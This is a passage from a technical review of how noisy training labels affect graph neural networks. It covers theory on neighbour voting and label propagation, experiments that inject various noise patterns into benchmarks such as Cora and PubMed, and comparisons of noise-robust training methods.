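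This works only if the model can't distinguish the ten papers. A more flexible model can fit all ten labels, including the wrong ones. Jamadandi and colleagues call a label memorized when including the node in training raises the model's probability for that label by more than 0.5. In their synthetic graphs, the GCN memorized fewer labels as homophily rose, and none when every edge joined nodes of the same class. It was most likely to memorize a node's label when nodes with similar features had different labels. They didn't add label errors, but a random wrong label on a typical node would also differ from the labels of nodes with similar features.

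### When the vote fails

The neighbour vote depends on several conditions that real graphs often don't meet. The table shows how often a majority vote gives the wrong class when there are two classes and 30% of the labels are wrong.

| Condition | 1 labelled neighbour | 3 labelled neighbours | 9 labelled neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All neighbours share the paper's class, errors independent | 30% | 22% | 10% |
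| 80% chance that a neighbour shares the class | 38% | 32% | 23% |
| 50% chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% chance | 62% | 68% | 77% |
| All share the class, but in half of neighbourhoods the labels are all right or all wrong together | 30% | 26% | 20% |

Most papers in a benchmark have no labelled neighbours. The average paper in Cora has about four neighbours. If 140 training labels are placed at random, the chance that none of a paper's four neighbours is labelled is 81%, and the chance that three or more are labelled is about 1 in 2,000. Dai and colleagues likewise note that the neighbours of a mislabelled node are unlikely to receive a correct label from elsewhere. A second message-passing step reaches more papers, but also more from other classes.

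**Heterophily.** When neighbours usually belong to the other class, more votes make the result worse, as the fourth row shows. A GNN can do better than a vote because it can learn that papers of one class mostly cite papers of another, although it still has to learn that pattern from the noisy labels.

If a misleading term leads the rater to make the same error across a group of linked papers, the labels of nine neighbours provide little more information than the label of one. The language model that missed an entire cluster in Cora is an extreme example. Collecting more labels from the same source wouldn't help.

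Pair noise is more likely than uniform noise to make a wrong label the most common one among a node's neighbours, because it gives all mislabelled nodes of a class the same wrong label. With three classes, a noise rate of 45% and nine neighbours of the same true class, the most common label is wrong about 20% of the time under uniform noise and 38% under pair noise.

### A denoising result for label propagation

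Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Label Propagation for Graphs with Heterophily and Label Noise*, turned the averaging argument into a theorem. They code the two classes as 0 and 1 and assume that each label flips independently with probability *e*. A node has *d* neighbours, each with probability *p* of sharing its class. One round of propagation mixes the node's own noisy label with the average of its neighbours' labels:

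$$\hat{y}_i = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{y}_i + \frac{\alpha}{d}\sum_{j}\tilde{y}_j$$

The theorem gives the expected squared difference between this mixture and the true label. Without propagation (α = 0) it is *e*. If all neighbours share the node's class and the new label comes entirely from them (α = 1), it is

$$e^2 + \frac{e(1-e)}{d}$$

For *e* = 0.3, that is 0.30 with one neighbour, 0.16 with three and 0.11 with nine. It never falls below 0.09, because the average label of a class 0 paper's neighbours tends towards 0.3 rather than 0. Rounding 0.3 to the nearest class would still give the right answer.

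A smaller squared error doesn't always mean better labels. Suppose a node has nine neighbours and each has a 50% chance of sharing its class. A vote among them is then no better than a coin toss. Yet the formula gives their average a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25/9 = 0.28, which is lower than the 0.30 for the original label, although the original label is right 70% of the time. The average has a lower squared error because it tends to be near one half, which avoids large errors.

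Cheng and colleagues' second theorem bounds the error of a GNN trained on the propagated labels. The GNN's error on the true labels is at most the lowest error any GNN of its kind could reach, plus twice the average absolute difference between propagated and true labels and some smaller terms. The theorem assumes that the GNN generalizes well from the propagated labels, which is much of what one would want to prove. Also, when all neighbours share the node's class, a round of averaging leaves the absolute difference at *e*, however many neighbours there are. With *e* = 0.3, the bound allows at least 0.6 of extra error, while guessing would give an error of only 0.5. The bound becomes useful only if the algorithm turns the averages into definite classes and most of those are right.

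### Noise blurs the labels around a node

Kumar and Hemachandra studied the neighbourhood label distribution, which is the share of a node's neighbours in each class. They proved that with uniform noise at rate *e* and *K* classes, the expected share of class *c* changes from $l_c$ to

$$l_c\left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right) + \frac{e}{K-1}$$

Suppose 80% of a PubMed paper's neighbours are type 2 and 10% belong to each of the other two classes. With 30% uniform noise, the expected shares are 59%, 20.5% and 20.5%. Entropy measures how evenly the labels are spread across classes. For three classes, it ranges from 0 bits, when all neighbours have the same label, to 1.58 bits, when the classes are equally common. In this example, the noise raises entropy from 0.92 to 1.39 bits.

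The same holds for pair noise and for any doubly stochastic transition matrix (one whose rows and columns all sum to 1). Kumar and Hemachandra proved this by writing the matrix as a mixture of reorderings of the classes. Reordering a distribution leaves its entropy unchanged, and the entropy of a mixture is never below the average entropy of the distributions in it.

The proof requires every node to have the same matrix, and errors that run in one direction can lower the entropy instead of raising it. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the neighbours are spread evenly over three classes, and the noise changes the shares to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the entropy falls. In another, 90% of the neighbours are in class 1 and the noise relabels the rest as class 1, which reduces the entropy to zero. Real errors may often run in one direction. PubMed's alphabetical rule, for example, can turn a type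 2 paper into type 1 but never the reverse.

The theorem also describes an expected distribution, but most nodes have only a few neighbours. Another theorem limits the difference between the entropy of the actual labels and the entropy of the expected distribution. For three classes, four neighbours and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.8 bits, which is more than the largest possible entropy. Kumar and Hemachandra acknowledge that where a neighbourhood is already mixed, an increase in entropy is likely only for nodes with very many neighbours.

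They also proved that uniform noise makes classes harder to tell apart by their neighbours' labels, assuming that classes are of equal size and that the table of the average share of each class's neighbours in every class is doubly stochastic. The noise affects both the neighbours' labels and the labels used to group nodes into classes. In a three-class graph where 80% of each class's neighbours belong to that class, 30% uniform noise lowers the measured share to about 47%, although no edge has changed.

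### The gap between these theorems and a trained GNN

Neither set of results shows that a GNN trained on noisy labels will lose accuracy, or how much. Kumar and Hemachandra connect their result to GCNs through an earlier argument that GCNs learn well when classes have distinct neighbourhoods. But noise in the recorded labels doesn't change the true classes, features or edges, which determine what a GCN could learn from enough data. Although moderate uniform noise makes neighbourhood labels look much more mixed, the best model on noisy labels is still the best on clean ones, as Toner and Storkey proved. Conversely, if raters mislabel a whole cluster in the same way, the entropy around its nodes may not change, yet the GNN would probably learn the wrong class for all of it.

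Cheng and colleagues tested how homophily affects trained models. In two heterophilic graphs, they replaced edges between classes with edges inside a class and flipped some of the training labels. Accuracy rose with homophily at every noise rate. At high homophily, a GCN trained with 40% label noise was more accurate than one trained on the original graph without added noise. This fits the averaging argument, but the researchers used the true labels to choose the new edges. The edges therefore gave the model information about the true labels, which made the task easier with or without noise.

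## Experiments that corrupt the training labels

To measure how much accuracy a GNN loses when some of its training labels are wrong, researchers add errors themselves. They take a benchmark's published labels, choose a noise rate and a pattern such as uniform or pair noise, and change that share of the training labels, usually along with the validation labels. They leave the test labels alone and compare the model's accuracy with that of the same model trained on the published labels. *PaSta* (2026), a paper on a new training method, still uses this design to test its method with uniform and pair noise.

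Corrupting labels deliberately gives researchers more control than an audit does, because they know which labels they changed and can raise the noise rate while keeping everything else the same.

### A plain GCN under uniform and pair noise

Wang and colleagues tested a plain GCN on eight graphs at noise rates up to 50%, with ten runs per setting. The table shows its accuracy (%) on four of the graphs.

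| Graph | Published labels | 10% uniform | 30% uniform | 30% pair | 50% pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 80.66 ± 0.54 | 78.58 ± 2.04 | 71.06 ± 4.39 | 65.36 ± 5.54 | 44.15 ± 8.52 |
| PubMed | 78.68 ± 0.49 | 74.61 ± 2.04 | 66.53 ± 6.23 | 62.91 ± 5.49 | 42.99 ± 9.12 |
| DBLP (co-authors) | 77.03 ± 0.35 | 75.24 ± 1.04 | 69.66 ± 2.72 | 62.56 ± 2.39 | 39.99 ± 7.94 |
| Amazon-Photo | 91.82 ± 0.69 | 89.42 ± 1.61 | 84.86 ± 3.27 | 79.26 ± 4.79 | 44.87 ± 14.90 |

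On Cora, 30% uniform noise lowered the GCN's score by about 10 points, and 30% pair noise lowered it by about 15. A rate of 30% is high compared with what auditors have found in published benchmarks. At 10% uniform noise, which is probably more realistic, scores on the four graphs fell by 2 to 4 points.

With 50% pair noise, the GCN's accuracy fell sharply, but no model could have done much better. At that rate, half of the papers in each class have the correct label and half have the partner class's label, so the labels don't indicate which of the two is right. A model that learned everything else and guessed between the two classes at random would have half of its usual accuracy. On all eight graphs, the GCN's accuracy was within four points of that.

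The standard deviation between runs on Cora also rose, from 0.54 points to 5.54 at 30% pair noise and 8.52 at 50%. Each run draws a new set of wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels varies, by about four percentage points either way at a 30% rate. Between 20% and 40% uniform noise, the GCN lost about 0.4 points of accuracy for each extra point of noise, so this variation explains only about 1.6 of the 4.39 points of spread. Most of the rest probably depends on which papers are mislabeled and which classes they are assigned.

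A real dataset comes with only one set of training labels. If 30% of Cora's training labels were wrong at random, the GCN's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 80%, depending on which ones were wrong. If a researcher retrained on that one set ten times, the ± figure would reflect only the variation from random starting weights, and the researcher could not tell whether the set was a lucky one.

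### Nodes beside a mislabelled node

Wang and colleagues also split the unlabelled nodes by their neighbours. The table gives the GCN's accuracy under 30% uniform noise on Cora, where papers average 3.9 links, and on Amazon-Photo, where products average 31.

| Unlabelled nodes next to | Cora | Amazon-Photo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correctly labelled training node | 80.8% | 92.2% |
| No training node | 72.0% | 89.8% |
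| A mislabelled training node | 51.6% | 87.0% |

On Cora, having a mislabelled neighbour rather than a correctly labelled one made a difference of 29 points. Uniform noise corrupts labels at random, so the two groups of papers should be about equally hard to classify, and the wrong label is the likely cause of the difference. Papers without a labelled neighbour are a less fair comparison because they probably have fewer links.

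Wang and colleagues conclude that the graph structure can amplify label noise, especially in sparse graphs. At this noise rate, however, having a labelled neighbour did not change a paper's average accuracy, but made it depend on whether the neighbour's label was correct. Accuracy was 80.8% beside a correctly labelled neighbour and 51.6% beside a wrongly labelled one. If 70% of labelled neighbours are correct, the average is 0.7 × 80.8 + 0.3 × 51.6 = 72.0%, the same as for papers with no labelled neighbour.

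Wrong labels on direct neighbours also can't explain most of the lost accuracy on Cora. About four in five of its papers have no labelled neighbour, and the GCN was right on only 72.0% of them, compared with 80.7% of all test papers when it trained on the published labels. These papers may be harder to classify than average, but the gap fits the theory that a wrong label does harm mainly through the weights that all nodes share.

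The small differences on Amazon-Photo are harder to interpret. With 31 links, a product next to a mislabelled training node is often next to a correctly labelled one too, and the definitions allow it to count in both groups. This overlap reduces the measured gap. It also suggests that dense graphs should be less affected by wrong labels, because correct labels can outweigh them. But the two graphs differ in much more than density, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

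Wang and colleagues also measured how often the GCN, at 50% noise, predicted the wrong recorded class for a mislabelled training node. On Cora, it did so for 93% of these nodes under pair noise and 76% under uniform noise. On Amazon-Computers, with 36 links per product, the shares were 70% and 22%. Wang and colleagues argue that uniform errors point in different directions and partly cancel out, while pair errors reinforce one another. The large gap on Amazon-Computers supports this. On PubMed, however, the GCN reproduced about 90% of the wrong labels under both kinds of noise, so the dataset's 60 training labels were few enough to memorize in either case.

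### Errors that depend on the node

Kim and colleagues compared uniform and pair noise with four kinds of instance-dependent noise on ten graphs. Three of these use a formula to decide which nodes are most likely to have a wrong label and which class replaces the right one:

- **Topology noise** gives more weight to classes that are common around a node. It uses a random walk that returns to the node with a probability of 90% at each step, so direct neighbours matter far more than distant ones. A node whose neighbours mostly belong to another class is likely to get that class as its label.
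- **Feature noise** compares a node's features with the average features of each class. A node that resembles another class is more likely to get that class's label.
- **Confidence noise** uses the predictions of a GNN trained on other parts of the graph. A node is more likely to get a wrong label if the GNN gives its recorded class a low probability.

For the fourth kind of noise, Kim and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to classify each node's text twice, once with an explanation and once without. If both answers differed from the published label, they replaced it with the answer that came with an explanation. The share of labels changed this way, such as 32% for the History graph of books, became the noise rate for the other kinds of noise on the same graph.

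The table shows the accuracy of GraphSAGE.

| Noise | History (32% wrong) | Cora-ML (31% wrong) | Texas (25% wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 83.2% | 87.0% | 79.7% |
| Topology | 81.7% | 80.2% | 65.9% |
| Feature | 82.4% | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| Confidence | 81.5% | 76.7% | 67.3% |
| Uniform | 82.4% | 73.6% | 67.8% |
| Pair | 78.8% | 66.5% | 64.9% |
| Language model | 66.5% | 70.3% | 58.6% |

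On History, uniform noise lowered the classification score by less than one point, although nearly a third of the labels were wrong. Language-model noise at the same rate lowered it by almost 17. The small drop under uniform noise is probably due to the amount of training data, since random errors largely average out over History's roughly 25,000 training labels. Scores on the other two graphs with more than 18,000 training labels also fell by less than two points under uniform noise, while the score on Cora-ML, which has only about 1,500, fell by 13.

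The Texas test set has fewer than 40 pages, so a single page changes the score by almost three points. The standard deviations on Texas range from about 5 to 10 points, and most of the differences between kinds of noise are too small to trust.

Feature noise did exactly as much damage as uniform noise on History, possibly because the books' similarities to different classes are close together. Suppose a typical book has a similarity of 0.9 to its own class and 0.8 to each of two others. Under the formula, its weight for an error is 1 − 0.9/2.5 = 0.64. An atypical book, with similarities of 0.8 to its own class, 0.9 to another and 0.8 to the third, has a weight of 0.68. If the weights are this similar, feature noise is nearly the same as uniform noise.

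### Which labels score the test

Kim and colleagues create noisy labels for the whole graph and don't state whether they test on those or on the published labels. They must use the published labels, at least for uniform noise. If 32% of the History test labels had been wrong at random, as the training labels were, even a perfect classifier could be expected to match only 68% of them, yet GraphSAGE scored 82.4%. They presumably test on the published labels for the other kinds of noise too.

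GPT-4o-mini's filtered labels match the published ones on 67.8% of the History books, and GraphSAGE matched 66.5% after training on them. On all six graphs that Kim and colleagues class as homophilic, the GNN's accuracy was within about five points of the rate at which its training labels matched the published ones. This suggests that the GNN learned the language model's way of classifying instead of averaging out the errors as it did with uniform noise.

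How bad that is depends on whether the published label or the language model's was right. If the language model's choice is as defensible as it was for the book about Islam, a GNN that learns to make the same choice loses accuracy without necessarily being wrong. Some of the 17 points may therefore reflect a difference between two defensible conventions. The filter makes this less likely by restoring the published label wherever one of the two answers agreed with it, but it doesn't separate repeated mistakes from repeated, reasonable choices.

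A small ± can also mislead when the label noise comes from a language model. Kim and colleagues generated ten noisy label sets for Cora-ML and found that the language model's errors repeatedly fell on the same papers, while uniform errors were spread across all of them. GraphSAGE's accuracy was 70.3 ± 1.27% with the language model's errors and 73.6 ± 3.19% with uniform ones. The language model's errors lowered accuracy more, but the result looked more stable because those errors barely changed from run to run.

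### Differences between architectures

Kim and colleagues compared six plain models, tuning the settings of each model separately for each graph. Under language-model noise, GraphSAGE had the highest average accuracy of the six.

| Model | Six homophilic graphs | Four heterophilic graphs | All ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphSAGE | 61.0% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Simple network without edges | 56.5% | 56.0% | 56.3% |
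| GCN | 60.5% | 38.2% | 51.6% |
| GAT | 59.9% | 27.6% | 47.0% |

Kim and colleagues attribute GraphSAGE's advantage to its separate weights for a node and its neighbours, which they argue reduce the spread of errors. But the advantage is almost entirely on the heterophilic graphs, and on the homophilic ones GraphSAGE was only half a point ahead of the GCN. Models that average over neighbours tend to struggle on heterophilic graphs even with good labels, so much of GraphSAGE's lead there may have nothing to do with noise. Comparing robustness requires measuring how much accuracy each model lost relative to its own accuracy on the published labels.

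### Errors that follow the edges

Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *EDN*, designed a kind of noise in which linked nodes tend to get wrong labels together. Their example is a forum where users label each other as helpful or unhelpful, so one bad exchange can affect the labels of both people. In the model, each edge is noisy with a fixed probability, independently of the others. There are three rules for what happens next:

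- Under the majority rule, a node's label changes if at least half of its edges are noisy.
- Under the veto rule, one noisy edge is enough.
- Under the sequential rule, each noisy edge changes the label in turn, and a later change can restore the original.

The new label follows the uniform or the pair pattern. With seven classes and a 25% chance that each edge is noisy, the uniform pattern gives the following chances of a wrong label.

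| Links of the node | Majority | Veto | Sequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 26% | 68% | 64% |
| 10 | 8% | 94% | 83% |

The veto and sequential rules therefore concentrate errors on well-connected nodes, while the majority rule rarely mislabels them. To compare the rules fairly, Kumar and Hemachandra adjusted the edge probability so that every rule had the same expected noise rate over the whole graph.

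At a 45% noise rate on CiteSeer, a GCN had 52.5% accuracy with ordinary uniform noise, 52.3% with the majority rule, 45.6% with the sequential rule and 43.9% with the veto rule. At 5% noise, all four results were between 72% and 74%. On Cora at 45% noise, the GCN's accuracy was about five points lower with the veto rule than with ordinary uniform noise. A graph transformer, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had nearly the same accuracy in both cases, 61.3% with the veto rule and 61.2% with ordinary uniform noise.

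The extra damage has two possible explanations, which the experiment doesn't separate. One is that linked nodes are wrong together, which weakens the vote among neighbours. The other is that the errors corrupt the labels of the best-connected nodes. With a 15% edge probability, a paper with 20 links has a 96% chance of a wrong label under the veto rule. In CiteSeer, that chance is spread over the other five classes, so the paper's true class is its least likely label.

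It's also unclear whether real errors follow this pattern. Kumar and Hemachandra don't compare their noise with labels from raters. In a citation graph, it seems at least as plausible that heavily cited papers are mislabeled less often, because more readers might notice a wrong category.

### Does collecting more labels help?

Most of these experiments use a fixed number of training labels. Markov's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How Does Label Noise Affect the Learning Curves of Graph Neural Networks?*, varied the number from 5 to as many as 1,280. It used ChebNet, an older GNN that the GCN simplifies. Markov corrupted only the training labels, so early stopping still relied on the published validation labels, which made the setting easier than in Wang and colleagues' tests.

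The thesis compares uniform noise with feature-based and structure-based noise. Feature-based noise gives nodes far from the average of their class the label of the nearest other class. Structure-based noise gives a random wrong label to nodes whose neighbours belong to other classes. The table shows F1 averaged over the classes, for 20 runs at a 30% noise rate.

| Graph | Training labels | Published labels | Uniform | Feature-based | Structure-based |
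| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 40 | 0.549 | 0.442 | 0.304 | 0.457 |
| Cora | 640 | 0.832 | 0.738 | 0.720 | 0.736 |
| PubMed | 40 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.442 | 0.535 |
| PubMed | 1,280 | 0.844 | 0.786 | 0.722 | 0.782 |

Quantity made up for a lot of noise. On Cora, 640 labels with 192 errors gave a much better model than 40 published labels.

Markov mainly concludes that the gap between published and noisy labels widens as the number of labels grows. The F1 scores in the table show the opposite. Under uniform noise, the gap shrank from 0.107 to 0.094 on Cora and from 0.148 to 0.058 on PubMed. The clearest evidence for widening is in the cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gives to the recorded class. So with more noisy labels, the model chose the right class more often, but its confidence in the recorded class fell further behind that of the model trained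 on published labels. Markov also recommends correcting labels over collecting more noisy ones when the noise rate is 30% or higher. That may be good advice, but Markov didn't test label correction or compare costs.

Feature-based noise was the most harmful kind in Markov's experiments, whereas Kim and colleagues found it milder than uniform noise on Cora-ML. The two studies define it differently. Kim and colleagues draw the wrong class at random, with probabilities that can be nearly equal, while Markov always chooses the nearest wrong class, so the errors reinforce one another much as in pair noise. Structure-based noise was relatively mild on homophilic graphs in both studies. Markov suggests this may be because a paper surrounded by papers from other classes already has a blurred representation, so the model learns less from its label.

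On Squirrel, a heterophilic graph of Wikipedia pages, 50% uniform label noise lowered F1 only from 0.228 to 0.204. The drop was small because the model had learned very little from the published labels, so it doesn't show that the model was robust to noise.

### Whole-graph classification

There is much less evidence for graph classification, where a wrong label can affect other predictions only through the shared weights. *Learning Graph Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2019) trained two GNNs, GraphSAGE and GIN, with uniform noise and tested them on unchanged labels. It uses GIN on MUTAG, a small set of molecules, to illustrate that neural networks can generalize very badly from noisy labels. *Rethinking the impact of noisy labels in graph classification* (2024) repeated this kind of test with GIN on MUTAG and the larger NCI1. At 30% noise, the difference between training loss and test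 loss was smaller on NCI1, which fits the idea that a model memorizes errors less easily when it has more examples. Neither study tests whether noise affects GNNs more on molecules or on citation graphs, and a fair comparison would need similar numbers of labels.

### Published labels are not clean labels

All of these experiments treat the published labels as correct, although audits have found errors in them. The "0% noise" baseline therefore already contains some errors. Suppose 7% of the labels in a three-class graph are wrong and a researcher adds 30% uniform noise. Of the 93% that were right, 30% become wrong, which is 27.9% of all labels. Of the 7% that were wrong, 15% change back to the true class, which leaves 5.95% of all labels still wrong. The real noise rate rises from 7% to about 34%, so the experiment measures the effect of the added errors but not of the original 7%.

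The same errors in the test labels distort the measured loss, and the direction depends on the kind of error. If they are independent of the model's errors, they shrink every difference, so the 12.2-point loss on PubMed under 30% uniform noise would correspond to a true loss of about 13.6 points. If the GNN had learned the raters' shared mistakes, its baseline score would be too high. Random noise in the training labels could then make it reproduce fewer of those mistakes, and part of the measured loss would not be a loss of true accuracy.

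A synthetic graph avoids this problem because the researchers set the true values themselves. In *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated graphs in which each node's value was a weighted sum of six features plus a small random term, and linked each node to its five most similar nodes. Adding strong random errors to 30% of the training values raised a GCN's mean squared error only from 3.49 to 3.65, while adding them to 60% raised it to 5.23. But the task was to predict a number, not a class, and the added errors averaged zero, so they tended to cancel out. We can therefore infer little from this result about raters who share a misconception.

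### Invented errors and real ones

The noise rate alone is a poor predictor of how much a GNN's score will drop. On History, mislabeling 32% of the training books lowered the score by 1 to 17 points, depending on which books were affected and which wrong labels they received. A claim that a GNN "tolerates 30% noise" therefore means little without a description of the error pattern. In these experiments, the patterns come from formulas or from a language model.

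Flipping labels also leaves a node's features and edges unchanged. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors in a node's features can lead to wrong edges and then to wrong labels. For example, a false profile on a social network could attract misleading connections, and a rater who looks at both could choose the wrong class. A GNN would then receive bad features, bad edges and a bad label that agree with one another, which is probably harder to overcome than a wrong label on a node whose features and edges are accurate.

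Kim and colleagues point out that image researchers have moved from uniform noise to datasets with errors made by human annotators, and that graph research has no comparable benchmark. Building one would require two sets of labels for the same papers, with training labels from raters working at normal speed and carefully checked labels for testing.

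## Experiments with training methods built to resist label noise

Standard training fits a GCN to every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this. General methods, mostly from image classification, treat each labelled node as a separate item, while graph-specific methods also use the edges. Researchers who propose a method almost always report gains. Wang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, who compared many of these methods and weren't promoting one of their own, found much smaller gains and often none.

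### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If researchers know how often each class gets which wrong label, they can build this into the loss. Suppose type 1 and type 2 papers each have a 20% chance of getting the other label. The transition matrix and its inverse are

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.33 & -0.33 \\ -0.33 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

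Backward correction uses the rows of the inverse as weights. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be a paper's ordinary losses under the labels "type 1" and "type 2". If the recorded label is type 1, the corrected loss is $1.33\,\ell_1 - 0.33\,\ell_2$.

If the model gives a type 1 paper a 90% probability of being type 1, $\ell_1$ is 0.105 and $\ell_2$ is 2.303. The corrected loss is then −0.63 if the recorded label is type 1 and 3.04 if it is type 2. These labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the average corrected loss is 0.105, the same as the loss for the correct label. Over many papers, training on noisy labels with the corrected loss should therefore resemble training on correct labels.

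With few labels, the correction can backfire. The corrected loss has no lower limit, because the term $-0.33\,\ell_2$ decreases without bound as the model becomes more confident in the recorded label. A network flexible enough to fit every label can keep lowering this loss by fitting the wrong labels too.

Forward correction avoids this by changing the prediction instead of the loss. It converts the model's probabilities into probabilities of the recorded labels, here 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% for type 1 and 26% for type 2. If the recorded label is type 2, the loss is 1.35 instead of 2.30, so a wrong label changes the weights less.

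*Learning Graph Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* appears to be the first work to apply this idea to GNNs. Its method, D-GNN, adds backward correction to GIN for classifying whole graphs. The experiments covered nine datasets with 20% uniform noise, so the true diagonal entries of the matrix were 0.8. The paper compares three ways of getting the matrix:

- The conservative estimate comes from the predictions of a GIN trained on the noisy labels. That network was almost certain of every label it had learned, and the average diagonal entry came out at 0.99 on all nine datasets. At 0.99, the weights in a two-class problem are 1.01 and −0.01, which corrects almost nothing.
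- The anchor estimate uses one example per class with a known correct label. Its diagonal entries averaged between 0.63 and 0.85, but the anchors came from the test data.
- The exact version uses the true matrix, which nobody would have in practice.

The paper's results do not fully support its claim that the anchor and exact versions consistently beat the original model. Even with the exact matrix, D-GNN was less accurate than plain GIN on three of the nine datasets. On a five-class dataset of Reddit discussions, GIN had 36.8% accuracy and all three corrected versions had about 20%, the same as guessing.

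The conservative version applies hardly any correction, so it should behave almost like plain GIN. Yet it scored 7 points higher than GIN on PTC (344 molecules) and 16 points lower on MUTAG (188 molecules). Since differences that large evidently arise with so little correction, it's hard to credit the correction for the gains of 2 to 7 points that the exact matrix brought on six datasets.

### Losses that limit the pull of one label

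A robust loss function limits how much a single label can affect the weights, and it needs no matrix. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a second term to the ordinary loss, in which the label and the prediction swap roles. If *q* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded class, the ordinary loss is −log *q* and the second term is *A*(1 − *q*), where *A* is a constant such as 4.

Suppose the model is confident that a paper is type 2, but its recorded label is type 1. When *q*, the probability the model gives to the recorded label, falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the ordinary loss rises by 1.6 and the second term by 0.16. The ordinary loss is therefore most sensitive to labels to which the model gives the lowest probability, while the second term is equally sensitive to all labels.

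The second term also has a useful property under uniform noise. Added up over all *K* possible labels, it always equals *A*(*K* − 1), whatever the model predicts. With a noise rate *e*, its average value is therefore a constant plus

$$\left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right) A\,(1 - q_{\text{true}})$$

where $q_{\text{true}}$ is the probability of the true class. For three classes and 30% noise, the factor in brackets is 0.55. The noise weakens the signal but doesn't change which predictions are best. Pair noise breaks the argument because the errors no longer spread over all the classes. SCE also keeps the ordinary loss, so the protection is only partial.

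### Finding and relabelling suspect nodes

Another approach is to look for labels that are probably wrong and drop or replace them. Co-teaching, which comes from image classification, trains two networks together. In each round, each network picks the items whose labels it fits best, and the other network trains only on those. This relies on networks fitting correct labels sooner than wrong ones. Dropping labels also shrinks the training set. If a method drops 30% of 140 labels, 98 remain, and some of the dropped ones were probably correct.

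Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*, use a small set of nodes with trusted labels, 50 in their experiments. A training label is suspect if the model would do better on the trusted nodes without it. Retraining once for every training node would take too long, so they estimate the change in the weights θ with an influence function:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

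Here *n* is the number of training nodes, and ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss at node *z*, which shows how strongly its label pulls on each weight. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how firmly the training labels as a whole hold the weights in place. Removing a node from a graph also removes its edges and changes its neighbours' representations, so the full formula has extra terms for that. The procedure, DeGLIF, has five steps:

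1. Train a GCN on the noisy labels.
2. For each training node, estimate how its removal would change the loss at each trusted node.
3. Flag the node if its removal would help enough. One version counts the trusted nodes that would improve and requires a share of 50% to 60%. The other, DeGLIF(sum), adds up the estimated improvements.
4. Give each flagged node the class that the GCN considers most probable, leaving out the recorded class.
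5. Train a second GCN on the new labels.

Step 4 rules out the recorded class, so if the GCN gives a flagged paper a probability of 0.5 for type 1, its recorded label, and 0.4 for type 2, the new label is type 2. Every false alarm therefore turns a correct label into a wrong one. The estimates in step 2 seem fairly good, though. When Kumar and Hemachandra removed single nodes and retrained, the predicted and actual changes in loss had correlations of 0.70 to 0.86.

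*Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ICGNN, a method that needs no trusted labels. ICGNN scores each labelled node by how strongly nodes with other labels influence it. It measures influence with the same kind of random walk as in the topology noise of Kim and colleagues, here with an 85% chance of starting over at each step. For each class other than the node's own label, ICGNN averages the influence of that class's labelled nodes on the node, then adds up the averages. It repeats this on a second graph, which links each labelled node to the five with the most similar representations, and averages the two scores.

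ICGNN then fits two bell curves to the scores, one for low scores and one for high scores, to estimate the probability β that each label is correct. The new label is a mixture of the recorded label, with weight β, and the predictions for surrounding nodes, with weight 1 − β. For example, if β is 0.3, the recorded label is type 1, and the surrounding predictions are 80% type 2 and 20% type 1, then the new label is 44% type 1 and 56% type 2. Mistaking a correct label for a wrong one therefore does less harm than in DeGLIF. The model also trains on unlabelled nodes, using provisional labels based on the predictions around them.

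The paper includes a theorem that the scores of correct and wrong labels can't overlap if the average influence from a node's true class exceeds one half. This can hardly ever happen, because the theorem assumes that all the influence on a node adds up to 1. The average over a class with *m* nodes is therefore at most 1/*m*, and the condition fails for any class with two or more nodes. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that no clear threshold exists when the average is small, which is why they use the bell curves. In practice, the evidence for the score is therefore experimental.

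### Adding edges to labelled nodes

NRGNN, the method of Dai and colleagues, changes the graph and keeps the recorded labels. It learns which nodes are similar, partly by training to tell real edges from randomly chosen pairs, and links unlabelled nodes to similar labelled ones. It then uses confident predictions on this denser graph as extra labels. A node whose only labelled neighbour has a wrong label may now have several other labelled neighbours to offset the error.

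NRGNN links to wrongly labelled nodes as readily as to correctly labelled ones, so it relies on most labels being right. A successor, RTGNN, therefore uses the same kind of test as Co-teaching to decide which labels to trust, and corrects some of the others.

### General methods in NoisyGL

Wang and colleagues ran seven general methods on the same GCN. The table shows accuracy (%) under 30% uniform noise on four of their eight graphs, averaged over ten runs. Besides the methods described above, the table includes the S-model, which learns a transition matrix together with the network; JoCoR, which trains two networks to agree; and active passive loss (APL), another robust loss function.

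| Method | Cora | PubMed | Amazon-Computers | Flickr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GCN | 71.1 | 66.5 | 77.3 | 49.8 |
| Forward correction | 72.5 | 65.6 | 49.0 | 21.5 |
| Backward correction | 72.1 | 65.6 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| S-model | 71.1 | 66.5 | 79.4 | 49.4 |
| SCE | 71.2 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 22.7 |
| APL | 72.4 | 67.6 | 79.3 | 45.6 |
| Co-teaching | 61.2 | 64.4 | 76.3 | 43.5 |
| JoCoR | 71.2 | 59.4 | 70.0 | 43.6 |

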